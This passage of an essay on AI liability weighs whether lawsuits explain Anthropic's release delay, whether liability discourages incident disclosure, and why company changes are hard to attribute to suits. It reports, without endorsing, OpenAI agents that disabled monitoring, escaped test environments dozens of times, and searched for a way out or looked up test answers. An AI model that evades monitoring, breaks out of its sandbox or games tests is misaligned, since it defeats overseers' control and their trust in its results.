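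Lawsuits alone are unlikely to explain the delay. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the delay eventually costs 5% of six weeks' revenue (an invented figure), the company will lose about $390 million. The precaution in the earlier example costs about the same, $400 million, but a strictly liable company with $131 billion at stake would pay only $66 million for it. Anthropic may believe the danger is much greater than in that example, or it may care about something besides liability.

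The company's structure makes the second explanation easier to believe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally chooses most of the board. Directors of an ordinary corporation can also justify spending on safety, but Anthropic's directors have a clearer legal basis for spending more than shareholders would like.

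Still, Anthropic was under legal pressure when it decided on the delay. In October, it had disclosed a breach involving its own models, and the White House task force responded by demanding that companies remedy all harm, as Eastland reported. California had sued Anthropic's main competitor two weeks before Amodei's announcement. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so a serious accident would have been especially costly.

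The delay may also have a small effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay's value depends more on whether Anthropic uses the six weeks to improve its security.

### Whether liability discourages disclosure

California's case against OpenAI relies heavily on OpenAI's statements. The state cites nearly ten years of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew of the danger, and quotes current and former employees on the risk of losing control. According to Boone, the state also used the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring, and a later research paper on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. The Florida Attorney General likewise claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements,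 and alleges everything else on "information and belief".

An executive at another lab could reasonably conclude that publishing such research is dangerous, just as punitive damages might lead a developer to hide its near misses.

Written risk analysis may be even more dangerous to a company than published research. In 1973, a General Motors engineer estimated that deaths from fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. Lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet used his memo, and in 1999 a jury awarded $4.9 billion, mostly in punitive damages. The judge later reduced the total to about $1.2 billion. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested the problem on several hundred mock jurors. The jurors tended to punish companies more for having weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement. Companies that valued a life more highly in their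 calculations were still punished, and sometimes faced larger awards.

This result is a problem for the theory of liability, which depends on companies comparing the price of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If Anthropic wrote down that a $400 million precaution would halve a 0.1% risk of disaster, and then decided not to buy it, that record would be the most valuable evidence in the victims' case. The company's lawyers might therefore advise engineers to discuss such comparisons by phone instead of putting them in writing.

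Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers and security professionals for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that companies often had lawyers direct the investigation of a cyberattack so that its results would stay confidential. Some lawyers told investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements. A frontier developer that handled a model's escape this way would protect itself in court but make it harder for its engineers to prevent another escape.

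The usual reply is that lawsuits also expose what companies would rather hide. Plaintiffs can demand internal emails and test results during discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must give the other relevant evidence. Minnesota's suit against the tobacco industry in the 1990s led to the release of about 35 million pages of documents.

The OpenAI case partly supports both sides. The company had publicly described 19 cases by mid-October. According to the California Attorney General, it then admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, but the state's investigation seems to have produced a higher count than voluntary disclosure did. Yet the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, OpenAI was disclosing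 some failures while under legal threat but withholding details of others.

Discovery is also slow and often ends early. Garcia's case settled before trial, so the public never saw most of what Character.AI and Google might have had to produce. A near miss that hurts nobody may lead to no discovery at all.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that companies may exaggerate the danger of openness about incidents. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that after the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, their rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole decline. Patients who receive an apology and compensation may also be easier to satisfy than state attorneys general.

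Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by separating investigation from blame. After a plane crash, federal law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in a damages suit, but they can use the facts its investigators found. A similar rule for AI would let a developer speak frankly about why its agents escaped, while victims could still prove that the agents had escaped. That seems better than the White House task force's request to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, because a careless company would still have to pay damages. The rule would work best if reporting were compulsory, since companies would then be penalized for staying silent.

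### What before-and-after cases can show

It is tempting to credit a lawsuit with whatever a company does next. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors shows why this is risky. In the weeks before it, the company faced several kinds of pressure at once:

- On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they protected children from companion chatbots.
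- On September 16, Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified in the Senate, with heavy press coverage.
- On October 13, California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots that lets injured users sue.
- On October 28, Hawley and his colleagues announced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.
- On October 29, Character.AI announced its ban.

Garcia's suit was a year old by then, and she had won her main ruling five months earlier. The new bill may have mattered more than the suit, but the senators might never have written it if Garcia had not sued and told her story in public. An outsider can't tell from the dates how much each pressure contributed, and even someone with access to the company's emails would struggle to work it out.

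The changes at OpenAI after July are just as hard to attribute to the threat of lawsuits. The company had to fix an embarrassing failure, reassure customers and answer a dozen or more attorneys general, and it would probably have improved its test environments even if none of them could sue.

A comparison between companies would be more informative. Pusateri says every major laboratory has the same problem, but California sued only OpenAI. If OpenAI's agents escape less often over the next two years while other laboratories' agents escape as often as before, the suit may be part of the reason. However, OpenAI also had the most publicized break-in, and that publicity could explain the difference instead. Its competitors can also read the complaint and fix their own systems before a state sues them. If they do, the suit will have deterred them too, and the comparison will wrongly suggest that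 it had no effect.

Catastrophes themselves provide no data. If a new monitor at OpenAI shut down an agent that was searching for a way out of its test environment, the company's log would not show whether the agent would have gone on to cut off a city's electricity or just looked up the answers to its test and stopped.
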